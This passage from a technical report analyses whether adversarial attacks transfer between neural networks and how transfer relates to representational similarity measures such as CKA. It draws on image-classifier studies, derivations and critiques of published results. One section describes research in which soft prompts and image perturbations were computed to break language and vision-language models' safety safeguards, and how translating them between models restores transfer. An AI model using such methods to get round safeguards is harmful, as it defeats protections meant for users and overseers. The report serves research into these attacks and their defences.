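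Cui's larger test is more informative. Cui and colleagues checked whether networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were more similar to each other than random networks were. In the first of eight blocks, ordinary CKA separated all 50 trained pairs from the random ones, so it ranked them correctly even though random networks can score very high. In the fourth block, it separated either none or 28% of them, depending on how the random networks were made, while the corrected score separated all 50. From the fifth block on, even the corrected score separated at most 4%.

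### Attacks and CKA in the same terms

The relation between CKA and attacks becomes exact if the features are linear. The derivation below is original to this report.

Let A's layer compute J_A x, where x is the list of pixel values and J_A is a matrix that gives the change in each feature per unit change in each pixel. A perturbation δ moves A's features by J_A δ. The squared length of that movement is δᵀG_A δ, where

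G_A = J_Aᵀ J_A.

G_A therefore determines how far any perturbation moves the features. Rotating the layer changes neither G_A nor CKA. G_B is the corresponding quantity for network B.

Now compute CKA. Put the n input images in a centred table Z, so that X = Z J_Aᵀ and Y = Z J_Bᵀ. Assume that the pixels are uncorrelated and all have variance s², which means that ZᵀZ is n s² times the identity matrix. Then YᵀX = n s² J_B J_Aᵀ. The factors of n s² cancel in the CKA formula, leaving

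CKA = tr(G_A G_B) / (‖G_A‖ · ‖G_B‖),

where tr(G_A G_B) is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is the cosine between the two G matrices.

The attack of length 1 that moves A's features the farthest is v, the top eigenvector of G_A. It moves B's features by √(vᵀG_B v), while the farthest any perturbation of length 1 could move them is the square root of G_B's largest eigenvalue. The ratio of the first distance to the second measures how well the attack transfers at the level of features.

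Both quantities draw on the same ingredients. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of G_A in descending order, with eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and let b and w stand for the same things in B. The top line of the CKA formula equals

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · wⱼ)²,

which has the same form as an expression that Kornblith and colleagues give for the principal components of representations. The squared movement that A's attack causes in B is

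Σⱼ bⱼ (v₁ · wⱼ)².

CKA adds up the overlap between all of A's directions and all of B's, weighted by sensitivity, while the attack uses only v₁. If a single direction dominates each network, both sums reduce to one term, and CKA equals the square of the attack's displacement ratio. Nguyen's networks come closest to this case because their first principal component accounts for most of the variance. The two measures can disagree much more when the networks have no dominant direction.

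### Three pairs of small networks

Suppose network A has the features (3x₁, x₂) and adds them to get its score, while network B has the features (0.3x₁, x₂) and multiplies the first by 10 before adding. Both compute 3x₁ + x₂, so any perturbation that changes A's label changes B's. Their G matrices are diagonal, with entries (9, 1) and (0.09, 1), and CKA is

(9 · 0.09 + 1 · 1) / (√82 · √1.0081) ≈ 0.20.

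A's best perturbation of length 1 is along x₁. It moves A's features by 3 but B's by only 0.3, although a perturbation along x₂ would move B's features by 1. Both scores still change by 3, because B multiplies x₁'s feature by 10. A stitching test would find the relation, because a linear connecting layer that divides A's first feature by 10 reproduces B's features exactly.

High CKA can go with poor transfer in the same way. Let the input have 1,000 dimensions, and let each network's G be the identity matrix with 9 added on one axis, a different axis in each network. Each network then has one direction with an eigenvalue of 10 and 999 with an eigenvalue of 1. CKA is

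(998 + 10 + 10) / (999 + 100) = 1018/1099 ≈ 0.93.

A's attack follows A's special axis. It moves A's features by √10, or about 3.16, but moves B's by only 1, which is 32% of the maximum possible in B. The high CKA comes from the 998 ordinary directions that the networks share, and the attack uses none of them. CKA would fall to 0.59 with 100 dimensions and 0.26 with 10, but the attack would still move B's features by 32% of the maximum. Whether B's label changes depends on how B computes the label from its features, which G doesn't determine.

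A last pair has the opposite problem. Suppose both networks have an eigenvalue of 1.21 on one shared axis, and each also responds, with an eigenvalue of 1, to 500 axes that the other ignores. The shared axis is the most sensitive one in both networks, so A's attack follows it and moves B's features as far as any attack could. Feature transfer is perfect, yet CKA is only 0.003 because the networks share just one of the 501 axes each responds to.

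The table also gives the scores from Cui's correction and from Procrustes. Its last two columns show how far B's features move, as a share of the maximum possible, under A's attack and under a random perturbation of the same length. The figure for the random perturbation is a root mean square.

| Pair | CKA | Corrected CKA | Procrustes score | A's attack | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
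| Identical functions | 0.20 | 0 | 0.54 | 30% | 74% |
| Different strongest axes | 0.93 | 0 | 0.95 | 32% | 32% |
| One shared axis | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 100% | 64% |

A high CKA score and a successful transferred attack can each occur without the other, and replacing CKA with Procrustes doesn't change this. Cui's correction does reveal the problem with the pair whose strongest axes differ. A network that only copied its input would have the identity matrix as its G, so the 0.93 comes from the geometry of the pixels, which the correction removes. But the correction also gives 0 to two networks that compute the same function, and almost 0 to the pair with perfect feature transfer.

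The random perturbations provide a baseline for judging an attack's success. In the pair with different strongest axes, A's attack moves B's features no further than random noise would, so showing only that the features moved would reveal nothing specific to A. This comparison takes little compute, and it would also help with the problem raised by Sabour's randomly weighted networks, whose deep representations were easy to move.

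CKA summarizes how two layers arrange many images, so it is better at detecting general agreement. A transferred attack shows whether the change that most disturbs one network also disturbs the other, which can be hard to see in CKA because it averages over hundreds of directions. The attack's result can also depend on which network is the source, while CKA is the same in both directions. In the pair with identical functions, B's attack moves A's features by 33% of the maximum, and A's attack moves B's by 30%. The gap can be much larger in other pairs.

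### Where real networks differ

The derivation measures a perturbation by its overall length, but most of the attacks described earlier limit how much each colour value can change. The best perturbation then tends to push every pixel to its limit, and it need not follow an eigenvector. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a per-pixel limit would remove the effect entirely if each special axis were a single pixel, because every perturbation that used the full budget on every pixel would move B equally far. If the special axes were two orthogonal patterns spread evenly over all the pixels, A's attack would again achieve 32%.

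Real layers are also non-linear, so J and G differ from image to image and describe only small changes around each one. An attack computes its perturbation for a particular image, while CKA summarises differences between images that may be far apart. A researcher could narrow this gap by adding many small random perturbations to one image, recording the change each one causes in the two layers' representations, and computing CKA on those changes. For small enough perturbations, this would estimate the cosine between the networks' G matrices at that image, though it would need the debiased estimator unless there were far more perturbations than units.

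The assumption about pixels matters most. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so photographs vary far more along some directions than others. CKA on photographs weights each direction by how much the photographs vary along it, but an attacker can use directions along which they barely vary. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained CIFAR-10 networks agreed mainly on their largest principal components. In the layer before the output, there were about ten of these, which matches the number of classes. This is good evidence that the networks separate photographs in similar ways, but it doesn't show how they respond to a pattern that no photograph contains.

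*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* points out that similarity scores can miss differences in which input features two networks use. Suppose that dog fur and dog ears always appear together, and that network A detects only the fur and network B only the ears. Their activations would rise and fall together on every photograph, so CKA would be 1. An attack on A could alter the fur but not the ears, leaving B's features unchanged. The failed transfer would reveal a difference that no score computed on ordinary photographs could find. Klabunde and colleagues similarly note that two networks' outputs may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out the differences.

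## What happens when a disturbance is added directly to another network's activations?

As the fur-and-wheels example showed, the effect of adding a vector directly to a layer depends on how the network arranges its units. A vector made for one real network seldom works on another unless both came from the same trained model or a researcher first translates the vector into the second network's coordinates.

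### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta and colleagues compare a network that computes w · φ(x) with a second network whose representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and whose weights are Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The changes cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks give the same score for every input, altered or not. Adding δ to the first network's representation changes its score by w · δ. Adding the same δ to the second network's representation changes its score by

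(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

The two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w. In the fur-and-wheels networks, Q swaps the two units, so adding (−2, 1) to network B has the same effect as adding (1, −2) to A. This is why it raised B's score.

Gupta and colleagues then calculate how much harm remains when Q is a random rotation or reflection. The most harmful δ of a given length for the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R is the harm this δ does to the second network divided by the harm it does to the first. R equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, and since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. Half the time R is negative, and the perturbation helps the second network instead of harming it. With H units, the average absolute value of R is about √(2/(πH)). At 512 units, the width of ResNet-18's last layer before the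 classifier, this is 0.035.

The paper describes the magnitude of the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but its own formula shows a much slower decline. Quadrupling the width to 2,048 units only halves the average, to 0.018. The probability of strong transfer does fall exponentially, because

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

The probability of a ratio of 0.2 or more is at most about 1 in 14,000 with 512 units and about 3 in a billion billion with 2,048.

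Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks need not differ by a random rotation. Many image classifiers follow each layer with a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, and a rotation that mixes units before a ReLU would usually change the network's function. Reordering the units preserves the function if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. There is therefore no reason to expect a unit that responds to fur to have the same position in two networks that started from different random weights. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) starts from the premise that separately trained networks have no common way of numbering their neurons.

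Reordering units can scramble a perturbation less than a random rotation does. If the weights in w have mean m and mean square q, the transfer ratio averages m²/q over all orders. This average is 0 when the weights average to 0, but 0.25 when their mean is half their root mean square. The part of a perturbation that raises every unit equally stays the same under any reordering, so two networks can show weak transfer even if none of their units match.

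Random rotations are a better model for transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer rescales each representation to a standard length before the next block processes it. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that if the coordinates change before this rescaling, the weights after it can compensate only if the change is a rotation with uniform scaling. This limits how two transformers that compute the same function can differ, but separately trained transformers don't compute exactly the same function.

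### Ten classifiers with different random seeds

To test the theory on image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would move them all to a chosen second class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They computed each perturbation on one, three, five or seven of the networks, then tested it on networks they had left out.

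The pixel perturbations succeeded on the unseen networks about as often as on their source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations at layers 5, 7 and 9 worked on their source networks but not on the others, while those at layer 1 occasionally worked partly on the others. Gupta and colleagues show the success rates only in scatter plots, so it is hard to give an exact size for the layer 1 effect.

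Pixel perturbations transferred between these same ten networks, so the failure of activation perturbations to transfer cannot mean that the networks compute very different functions. Two further results fit the explanation that the networks' coordinates differ. First, a larger budget made the activation perturbations stronger on their source networks but no better on others. When the coordinates are scrambled, a larger push moves the representation further but seldom towards the chosen class. Second, computing the perturbation on seven networks instead of one didn't help, since an eighth network's ordering can't be predicted from seven unrelated ones. Using several networks should have strengthened any part of the perturbation that works regardless of ordering, so that part was probably small or had little effect.

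Gupta and colleagues suggest that layer 1 did better because the representations had not yet diverged much at that depth. The spatial layout of a convolutional layer may also have helped. Reordering its channels does not change where features are in the image, and early layers keep more spatial detail than later ones. A perturbation concentrated on the animal's head would therefore disturb the head in both networks, even if it disturbed the wrong channels.

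Two features of the test widen the gap between pixels and activations. First, it counts a success only when a network gives the chosen class, so a perturbation that made a second network give a different wrong label would count as a failure. Second, Gupta and colleagues set large limits on the perturbations, from 0.25 to 1 for any single value. If this refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest limit is about four times the 16/255 common in the attacks described earlier, which would make it unusually easy to fool a network by changing pixels.

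### Language models with and without a common ancestor

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the vectors that represent a text's words. A soft prompt isn't added to existing activations, but the same problem of coordinates applies because every model learns its own vectors for words. The researchers computed soft prompts that made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. A soft prompt fits only models of the same width, so they divided eight independently developed models into three groups, with 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 units per layer. Most soft prompts that worked on one model had no effect on the others in its group. The method was unreliable even on the source models, which the researchers list among the limits on their conclusions.

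They also tested 13 versions of Llama 3 3B: the original and four checkpoints from each of three fine-tuning runs (further training on new data) of up to 800 steps. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the versions, and many worked as well on the new version as on the source. The researchers then compared representations of 100 text samples using CKA and the cosine between two versions' representations of each sample, averaged over the samples.

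| | Versions of one model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Above 0.9 | Below 0.05 |
| CKA | Above 0.99 | About 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Transfer of soft prompts | Consistent | Mostly absent |

Some independent pairs had a CKA as high as the fine-tuned pairs. Gupta and colleagues don't report each pair's CKA alongside its transfer result, but only seven pairs among the eight models have matching widths, and soft prompts mostly failed to transfer across them. Pairs with a CKA near 0.99 were therefore very probably among the failures. The theory predicts this, because a rotation leaves CKA at 1 but destroys the effect of an activation perturbation.

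The CKA of 0.99 may overstate how alike those models are. With 100 samples and 2,048 to 5,120 units, even two tables of independent random numbers would have a CKA of 0.95 to 0.98. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so the small sample must inflate their scores less, as the scores near 0.4 confirm. The formula printed in the paper also omits the centring step. If the calculation omitted it too, any large component shared by all of a model's representations would push the score towards 1. Murphy and Brostow used a debiased score and many more inputs. They found an average CKA of 0.76 between the late-layer activations of language models from different families, which is still high for models that can't exchange soft prompts.

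The cosine separates the two groups perfectly, but it depends on coordinates just as the perturbations do. Fitting a rotation can raise it without changing what either model represents. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) reports an average relative increase of 328% on held-out data after Procrustes alignment. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) made a similar comparison for two vision transformers of equal width pre-trained on different data, and concluded that the fitted map improved the match between coordinates while preserving the relations between inputs that CKA measures.

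Fine-tuned versions inherit both their features and their numbering of units from the original model, so either could explain why soft prompts transfer between them. A researcher could test this by rotating one version's internal coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate, which would leave the model's function and its CKA with the other versions unchanged. If soft prompts then stopped working, the numbering was responsible. Gupta and colleagues similarly mention that a defender might randomly permute a model's weights to block such attacks.

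### Images in vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the design they studied, an image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process. They cite two studies from 2024 in which image perturbations meant to break a model's safeguards showed almost no transfer to other models, even when computed on eight models at once. Text perturbations sometimes did transfer. Gupta and colleagues computed them on two models at a time and tried them, without any image, on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across the target models, and tended to be higher for targets built on the same language model as the sources.

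Gupta and colleagues explain the contrast by treating an image as an activation perturbation. They argue that each projector maps images to its own region of the language model's space, so the same change to an image produces unrelated vectors in different models. This is plausible but goes beyond their theorem. Pixels are an input to the whole vision-language model, so if two models computed the same function of their images, every change to the pixels would transfer, even if their projectors used different coordinates. The failed transfers therefore suggest that the models respond differently to altered images, which different coordinates alone could not cause.

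In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues added the perturbation after the projector, to the vectors entering the language model, and computed it using the language model alone. These perturbations did transfer. The abstract attributes this to similar representations at that point, but the similarity measurements, made on 100 CIFAR-10 images, found no pair of models with closely matching representations just after the projector. Both findings can hold if the target models' language models respond to incoming vectors in similar ways. The measurements compare the vectors that each projector produces from photographs, while the added vectors bypass the projectors and depend only on the language models. Models built on the same language model should respond most alike, for the same reason as the fine-tuned versions of Llama.

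### Translating the vector first

If the two networks differ only in their coordinates, translating the perturbation into B's coordinates should restore the transfer. To do this, a researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, fits a map from A's activations to B's, applies the map to the vector from A and adds the result to B's activations. In the fur-and-wheels case, the fitted map would swap the two units and turn (−2, 1) into (1, −2). Adding this to B's activations of (1, 3) gives (2, 1) and a score of −1, the same score that the original vector produced in A.

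Most of the tests use steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to push its output towards some property. They often make one by subtracting the average activation for texts without the property from the average for texts with it. A steering vector is also an activation perturbation, though computed for a different purpose, so adding one to another network raises the same question of whether the two networks' activations share coordinates.

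Early tests in 2025 mostly used models from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a learned linear map to carry vectors between Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. These vectors change the language of the response. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map on the vectors that the models use to score each possible next word. After mapping, vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters usually had effects on the 8-billion version similar to those of the original vectors. Models in one family share much of their training, so these results are weaker evidence about independently developed networks.

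*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also moved steering vectors from small models to large ones, but, unusually, its map includes the constant offset p from the fit, turning each vector v into Av + p. The offset belongs in a map between representations, but a steering vector is the difference between two representations, and subtracting them cancels the offset. Including p adds the same shift to every translated vector, which could help or hinder the transfer for reasons unrelated to shared features.

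Murphy and Brostow tested models from different families and added stronger controls. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words, then used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. They judged each carried direction by its side effects. A push towards "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They compared the changes in about 2,500 other words with the changes produced by the target model's own direction for the same word.

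They also transferred word directions to Qwen3-VL (a vision-language model), SDXL (an image generator), and classifiers trained on ImageNet without any text. The table compares the rotation with the best linear map of any kind and with the target's own vector.

| Transfer and measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models: correlation of side effects, late layers | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 by definition |
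| Language model to Qwen3-VL: new object reported | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL: new object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier: rise in log odds | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model: rise in log odds | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

Rotations fitted on deliberately mismatched words had almost no effect. This control matters because a map between layers with thousands of units can fit many accidental patterns. Testing on new words guards against the same problem. In another test with Qwen3-VL, the researchers placed two dog photographs side by side and added a translated vector to only one half. The model reported the new object in that half in 92% of tests, so the vector did more than force a particular word into the answer.

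Between language models, a rotation recovers about 92% of what the best linear map achieves, and the rotated vector's side effects closely resemble those of the target model's own vector. This is good evidence that transfer between independent language models fails largely because their coordinates differ. The evidence is indirect, because a direction for a word is a different perturbation from a soft prompt that breaks a safeguard. A later version of Gupta's paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, addresses the original failures more directly. It reports that aligning the representation spaces restores transfer for both activation attacks on language models and image attacks on vision-language models.

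The match between classifiers and language models is much looser. A translated vector raised the log odds of the intended class in all 437 pairs, but by only 20% to 23% as much as the target's own vector. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a general push towards dogs, for example, rather than one breed. Some of the effect doesn't need learned features in the middle layers. In a control, replacing a classifier's trained blocks with random ones still left a rise of 1.81, down from 6.39.

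### What a fitted map leaves open

A map can match two models' activations without matching the effects of disturbing them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these two kinds of match in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted linear maps on neutral text, then used them to carry over steering vectors and probes for truthfulness and sentiment. A probe is a list of weights that turns a representation into a score for how strongly a property is present. Steering vectors and probes must be translated differently. If B's fur unit is five times as active as A's, a push in that direction must be multiplied by five when carried from A to B, but a probe's weight must be divided by five. A rotation changes both in the same way, so it can hide this difference.

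Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The probe measure also tolerates more error, because a probe only has to rank texts in roughly the right order and can do so even if its direction is somewhat off. The result is a reason to check steering separately, but it doesn't establish that models share what they detect more than what they use.

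Murphy and Brostow found a clearer sign of the same gap when they pushed two language models towards the same word, using each model's own direction. The two patterns of side effects had a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.45. A vector transferred from A to the right place in B can therefore have nearly the same effect as B's own vector, yet different consequences from those it had in A. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) propose directly comparing models' sensitivities to small perturbations.

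A fitted map may also fail to translate an attack. Truong and Phan point out that a rotation fitted on a set of activations is determined only in the directions along which those activations vary. Steering vectors made from average activations lie in these directions by construction, so they have a good chance of surviving translation. An attacker's vector can lie mostly outside them, where a rotation may send it anywhere and a regularised linear map will shrink it towards zero. The translated attack might then fail even if the two networks share the weakness. To rule this out, a researcher would have to include perturbed activations in the fit, or at least report how much of the attack vector lies within the directions that the fit determines.

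Alignment also does not necessarily make one network's classifier interchangeable with another's, even when their representations have almost identical geometry. Truong and Phan trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until their last representations had nearly the same simple geometry. They aligned every pair with a rotation, which left a reconstruction error of about 13%. They then translated each network's classifier into the coordinates of the others and recorded the average scores it gave to each digit. They could tell which network the classifier came from using these scores alone in all 20 ordered pairs. The p-value was 0.0083, the smallest the test could produce with only five networks.

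## Do networks with similar representations exchange attacks more readily?

In the small constructed networks described earlier, CKA and attack transfer could disagree completely. Studies of trained image classifiers and language models have found that attacks usually transfer more readily between closely related networks. Among unrelated networks, the link between similarity and transfer is weak or reversed, and much of it seems to depend on how easily each target breaks under any attack.

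### Nearby decision boundaries

An attack changes a target model's label by pushing the input across the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs with different predicted labels. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues used decision boundaries to explain transfer between models, without examining internal activations. They first counted the separate directions in which a source model is vulnerable.

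Let g be the gradient of the source network's error with respect to the pixels. For small changes, a perturbation r raises the error by about g · r, so the most effective step follows g. Suppose a fraction α of that step's effect is enough to cause a mistake. Any other step of the same length works if the cosine of its angle with g is at least α. For directions at right angles to each other, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² such directions can work. If a quarter of the effect is enough, the limit is 16. Doubling the step length halves α and quadruples the limit.

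Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 such directions on the source, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations in the space spanned by these directions fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. With two convolutional networks, the source had about 15 directions and only two transferred, although random combinations still fooled the target in 63% of cases.

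The researchers also measured how far an image has to move in a given direction to cross each network's boundary. For two fully connected networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 units away on average in the direction of an attack, and the target's was only 0.32 units nearer or farther. The attacks had a length of 5, so they usually went past both boundaries. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of a real image from another class.

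The comparison included a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. A logistic regression has no middle layers and so no learned representation, yet its decision boundary lay close to the network's. (With the support vector machine as the source, the gaps between boundaries in the attack direction were much larger, which the researchers attribute to their implementation.) Attacks can therefore transfer between models that have almost nothing in common internally, at least on a task as simple as recognising digits.

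Attacks transfer between networks partly because of the data. On images of 3s and 7s, the shift between class averages described earlier reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%, but a convolutional network still labelled 76% of the images correctly.

However, the features a model uses can matter a great deal. In the modified digits on which attacks failed to transfer, the researchers had added a signal to two centre pixels, whose values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can read the digit from the product of the two values, but a linear model can't. Attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time before this change, but afterwards each model had a weakness that the other lacked. Different features clearly prevented transfer here, although the researchers had to build the case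 deliberately.

### CKA and transfer in 20 image classifiers

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) looked for a correlation between CKA and transfer in 20 ImageNet-style architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet201. Their score for a pair of networks averages CKA over every pairing of layers, including the first layer of one network with the last layer of the other. The scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, two small networks designed for mobile devices, and the least similar was VGG11_BN and DenseNet201.

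Klause and Bunzel also devised a score that leaves out most pairs of mismatched layers. The CKA values form a grid, with each network's layers along one side. To compute the Diagonal Box Similarity score, they draw a line from corner to corner, put a box around every point on the line, and average the values inside the boxes. With boxes extending five layers in each direction, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and networks from the same family stood out more clearly.

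CKA was highest in the first layers, fell through the middle and rose somewhat near the output. Klause and Bunzel suggest this is because early layers all detect edges and textures, while final layers all prepare a classification. But Cui and colleagues found that early layers can score highly even in random networks. The layer type with the highest scores, DataParallel, is a PyTorch wrapper rather than a feature layer. It divides a batch of images between processors and returns the output of the whole network. If the researchers recorded that output, the scores at the first position partly reflect the networks' final classifications.

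This curve doesn't match the one for attacks, which transferred best from much later layers in Huang's and Inkawhich's experiments. The comparison is loose because the studies used different networks, but it doesn't support the idea that the layer with the highest CKA is the best one to attack.

Klause and Bunzel then tried 14 attack settings between the networks. The table gives the average success rates they report for transferred attacks, with standard deviations in percentage points.

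| Attack | Any wrong class | Chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
| Carlini & Wagner, L0 | 92% (3) | 93% (3) |
| Carlini & Wagner, L2 | 93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | not tested |
| Spatial Transformation | 94% (3) | not tested |
| Square Attack | not tested | 94% (3) |
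| Boundary Attack | not tested | 94% (3) |

These figures are hard to interpret because Klause and Bunzel don't define success or state the images and perturbation budget they used. Attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against the network they were computed for, less often than most of the transferred attacks. PGD and FGSM also succeeded more often when they had to produce a particular wrong class than when any error counted. The Carlini & Wagner and DeepFool attacks look for the smallest change that fools the source network. By Tramèr's account, an attack that stops just past the source's boundary should often fall short of the target's, yet these attacks have some of the highest success rates in the table.

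All of this would make sense if the rates for transferred attacks were really the share of images that the target still labelled correctly. The conclusion that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks would then be backwards. This reading isn't certain, because the 87% for attacks on their own network would have to measure something different. The paper's text also gives a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted PGD across networks, which can't be right if the average is 46%.

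The uncertainty matters less for the correlations. For each source network and attack, Klause and Bunzel compared the source's similarity to the other 19 networks with the attack's success rates on them. They used four correlation measures and reported only absolute values, so swapping success rates for failure rates would change little. But the absolute values don't show whether similar networks exchanged attacks more readily or less readily.

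No attack's success rate correlated consistently with representational similarity across all sources, and the Diagonal Box score did no better than ordinary CKA. AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet sources showed signs of a correlation, but ResNets and RegNets showed none. Some correlations exceeded 0.8, which is unlikely to happen by chance with 19 targets. However, the success rates of PGD and FGSM attacks from AlexNet differed by only about 7 percentage points between targets.

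Network size could explain this pattern without a direct link between similarity and transfer. Klause and Bunzel found that CKA falls as the difference in the number of layers grows, and that the reported success rates rise with the size of the target. If the source is one of the smallest networks, larger targets will have lower CKA and higher success, so the correlation will be negative. It will be positive if the source is one of the largest, because larger targets will then have higher CKA as well as higher success. For a mid-sized source, the two tendencies largely cancel. AlexNet and the VGG networks have few layers and the DenseNets have many, so the correlations appear roughly where this explanation predicts. A researcher could test it by comparing only targets of similar size, or by publishing the signs of the correlations.

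### Predicting transfer from similarity

Klause and Bunzel report a more positive result from a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no splits. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Its squared error was close to zero for the black-box and Carlini & Wagner attacks, but that alone is little evidence of accuracy because the success rates of these attacks vary so little. Their standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would give a squared error of about 0.03², or 0.0009.

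The tree's squared error, though, was 94% to 99% lower than that guess's, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points instead of 3. For attacks aimed at a chosen class, 91% to 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate, compared with 71% to 74% for untargeted attacks.

The tree's predictions need not have relied on similarity, because it also received the number of layers in each network, which comes close to identifying the network. Each target appears with 19 sources, and a random split puts most of those pairs in the training data. The tree could therefore learn the usual success rate for each target and repeat it for a new source. The similarity scores might also have helped by identifying pairs of networks. If the researchers pooled the two Carlini & Wagner attacks, as their grouping suggests, the same pair could appear in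 training with one attack and in testing with the other. A similarity score with enough decimal places would identify the pair, and the tree could reuse its success rate, which is almost the same for both attacks. Training the tree without similarity scores, and testing it on networks absent from the training data, would settle both doubts.

On all white-box attacks pooled together, the tree did worse than guessing the average, but this isn't a fair test because the pool mixes attacks with very different success rates and the inputs don't identify the attack. Untargeted FGSM is a fairer test because it is a single attack with plenty of variation to predict (a standard deviation of 22 points). Similarity and layer counts together were least useful here, where networks differed most, and the tree's squared error was 126% higher than that of guessing the average.

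### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing layers by using transfer itself as the measure. They take images that networks A and B both label correctly, compute attacks on each network and try them on the other. The score is

SAT(A, B) = log[100 · (share of A's attacks that fool B + share of B's attacks that fool A) / 2],

where log is the natural logarithm and a small minimum value prevents the logarithm of zero. SAT stands for Similarity by Attack Transferability. If A's attacks fool B on 30% of the images and B's fool A on 10%, the average is 20% and the score is log 20, or 3.0. The highest possible score is log 100, or 4.6.

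They applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using 50 steps of PGD, a budget of 8/255 and 5,000 images. They also trained or collected many versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S. The table shows their average scores converted back into fooling rates. These are typical rates, not exact averages, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to high values.

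| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average transfer score across the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%, compared with 69% between two ResNet-50s trained with different seeds. All the networks classify ImageNet about equally well, so a shared task and comparable accuracy are not enough to produce high transfer. Changing how a ResNet-50 is trained also reduces transfer, from 69% to 26%.

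Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 design choices and tested which ones best predicted the scores. The type of architecture (convolutional network or transformer, for example) mattered most. The design of the stem, the first layers that take in the pixels, mattered about as much as basic components such as the activation function. Networks that take in pixels the same way may pass the same small patterns on to later layers, so a pair of networks could have a high score even if their deeper features are quite different.

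The score also does not separate similarity from fragility. A network that breaks under almost any perturbation will have a high score with every other network, because half of each score comes from attacks on that fragile network. The random-noise baseline described earlier would help, as would comparing each pair's score with the average for the two networks.

The score is calculated from transfer rates, so it can't show that similar networks exchange attacks more readily. It needs an independent check, and Hwang and colleagues used ensembles. Averaging the outputs of two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes, so it should help less when the networks are similar. Over all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between the score and the reduction in error was −0.32. The direction is as expected, but the score accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Pairs from the same group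 of similar networks reduced the error by 7.1% on average, compared with 7.8% for both pairs from different groups and random pairs.

Hwang and colleagues also found that networks with high scores tend to misclassify the same ordinary images. Both checks concern the networks' outputs, so they suggest that transfer reflects some real similarity in behaviour but don't show whether the networks use the same features to reach their answers.

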